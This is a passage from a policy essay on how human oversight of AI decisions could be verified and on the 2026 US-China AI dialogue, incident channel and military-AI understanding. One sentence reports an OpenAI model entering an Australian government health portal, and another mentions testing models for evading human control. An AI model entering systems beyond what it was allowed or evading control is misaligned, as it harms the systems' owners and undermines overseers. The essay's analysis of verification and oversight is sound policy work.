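| Evidence | What it can reveal | How a firm could fake it |
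|---|---|---|
| Logs | Who approved each decision, and how quickly | Leave files open for longer without reading them |
| Override rates | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the AI | Overturn a quota of unimportant decisions |
| Staffing records | Whether reviewers had enough time | Hire reviewers and give them other work |
| Test cases | Whether reviewers catch known errors | Recognise the tests and handle them with more care |
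| Visits by inspectors | Whether reviewers can explain their decisions | Pick and coach the staff whom inspectors meet |

Staffing records are the closest equivalent to a count of chips. Suppose an insurer refuses 300,000 claims a year and says that a doctor spends ten minutes on each. That would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full-time. If the insurer has only three doctors on its payroll, it is not telling the truth. But having 30 would not prove that anyone read the files.

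Inspectors can still deter nominal review by making it expensive. If an insurer has to document ten minutes of a doctor's time for every refusal, in both its payroll and its logs, it pays for those minutes whether or not the doctor reads anything, so it saves very little by pretending. In the enforcement condition, such checks reduce the gain from defecting, so they can work even when the chance of detection is low. They do not solve the problem of reviewers who stop paying attention because the AI is almost always right, which test cases address better.

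*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to work out what the two countries could check. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, and its authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked, and discuss three complementary kinds of verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The mechanisms vary in maturity, and the two countries would need more research and testing to find arrangements that both could accept.

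Human oversight is an especially difficult goal to turn into a checkable claim. "People remain in charge" is too vague to check. A claims department could instead be required to send no refusal until a qualified employee has had the file open for five minutes. That is easy to check, but the employee could comply without reading the file. A sealed digital log could prove that nobody altered the record afterwards, and monitoring software could confirm which AI system produced the recommendation, but an inspector would probably have to question the reviewers to find out whether they understood the cases.

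Governments would also hesitate to let foreign inspectors read their citizens' medical claims. Certification reduces this problem because domestic inspectors can read the files while foreign inspectors examine how the domestic ones work. Certification would be much harder for weapons, because an army would have to show a rival how its systems select targets, which could help the rival defeat them. And the only difference between a drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which the army could change as soon as the inspectors left.

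### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2023 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI, and officials met in Geneva about six months later. According to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), the Americans wanted to talk about misuse of AI while the Chinese focused on US export controls. Officials had described the meeting as the first of several, but no others followed. In 2024 Biden and Xi also affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

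Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. China announced an AI dialogue as a formal result, but Washington at first issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the negotiators left out export controls on chips. They thus avoided the subject that had divided them in Geneva, but they also did not discuss the hardware a computing treaty would have to cover.

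After Xi visited Washington later that week, each government published its own account. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). It announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

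China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement. The two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry had already described a first AI dialogue, held as part of that month's trade talks.

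According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the two governments' public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after an alert. The agenda is also uncertain. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), but China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

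China and the United States may also want different things from their dialogue on AI. When a reporter asked whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN would give smaller countries a voice, but a computing limit mainly requires agreement among the few countries that can train frontier models, and two governments can usually settle details faster than almost 200.

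Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version, in which no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Under the narrower version, a general could approve an operation and then let drones choose their own targets, which the broader version would forbid.

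The official Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions. China may accept everything Bessent described, but without a joint text, neither country can hold the other to a particular wording. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

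Even an agreed text would have to define "involved". An officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 50 targets is involved, but the review is nominal, and far more is at stake than in an insurance claim. Like a claims reviewer, the officer would need enough information, time and authority to refuse.

### Do talks help if they bind nobody?

The incident channel could be useful even without penalties, because both governments gain if they avoid mistaking an accident for an attack. This makes the situation closer to a coordination game than a prisoner's dilemma. In June, an OpenAI model entered an Australian government health portal. If the portal had been Chinese, Beijing would have had to work out whether the US government had ordered the intrusion. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation that neither side wants.

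The explanation has to be believable, though, and a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes technical subgroups that include industry and cybersecurity representatives, and a joint review after each incident. Such a review could compare records from both countries and make a false explanation riskier. Governments may still stay silent because an alert would reveal a weakness or a secret capability. The two sides therefore need to agree in advance on what they will report, ideally before either has an incident to hide.

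The military understanding might also hold without inspections in some situations. Neither Trump nor Xi has an obvious reason to want software to start a war without their approval. Keeping a person in charge of that decision may be each country's best choice whatever the other does, in which case neither would gain by breaking the agreement. The temptation to hand decisions to AI is much greater in missile defence or a battle between drone swarms, where a few seconds of human deliberation could decide who wins. Promises need verification in these cases, where it is also hardest to do.

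Supporters of the talks also hope they will lead to something stronger. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, argues that efforts to keep AI under control need time above all, and that the two countries can help provide it. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, published a more optimistic article arguing that the two countries are beginning to converge on the importance of AI safety. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Sedensky (2026, *Bessent*) that the notification system sets a precedent other countries may follow.

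But neither government has so far promised to limit training, computing power or the use of AI in research, so a company that holds back still gives up the same advantage to its rivals. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The talks could even delay restraint if politicians cite them as proof that they are already dealing with the problem.

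The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow gives some support to optimism about international agreements, since the two governments agreed a partial ban on nuclear tests within weeks of setting it up. However, the hotline did not cause the ban. Both came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the two governments. A more recent precedent is the Geneva talks of 2024, which were not followed by a second meeting.

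On balance the talks seem worth having, mainly because they require little and could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. They would do more for restraint if the participants also used them to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends limited exchanges about emerging threats and about ways to test models for dangerous capabilities, such as evading human control. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider which kinds of joint research risk giving a rival sensitive information or stronger AI. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

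A good start would be a small trial in which two countries each declare the number of chips in one civilian data centre and let the other's experts check the figure without seeing the models or data inside. Neither country would have to slow down or trust the other. They would learn how often inspectors miss hidden chips and how often they raise false alarms. Both rates are needed to work out what penalty could enforce a real limit.
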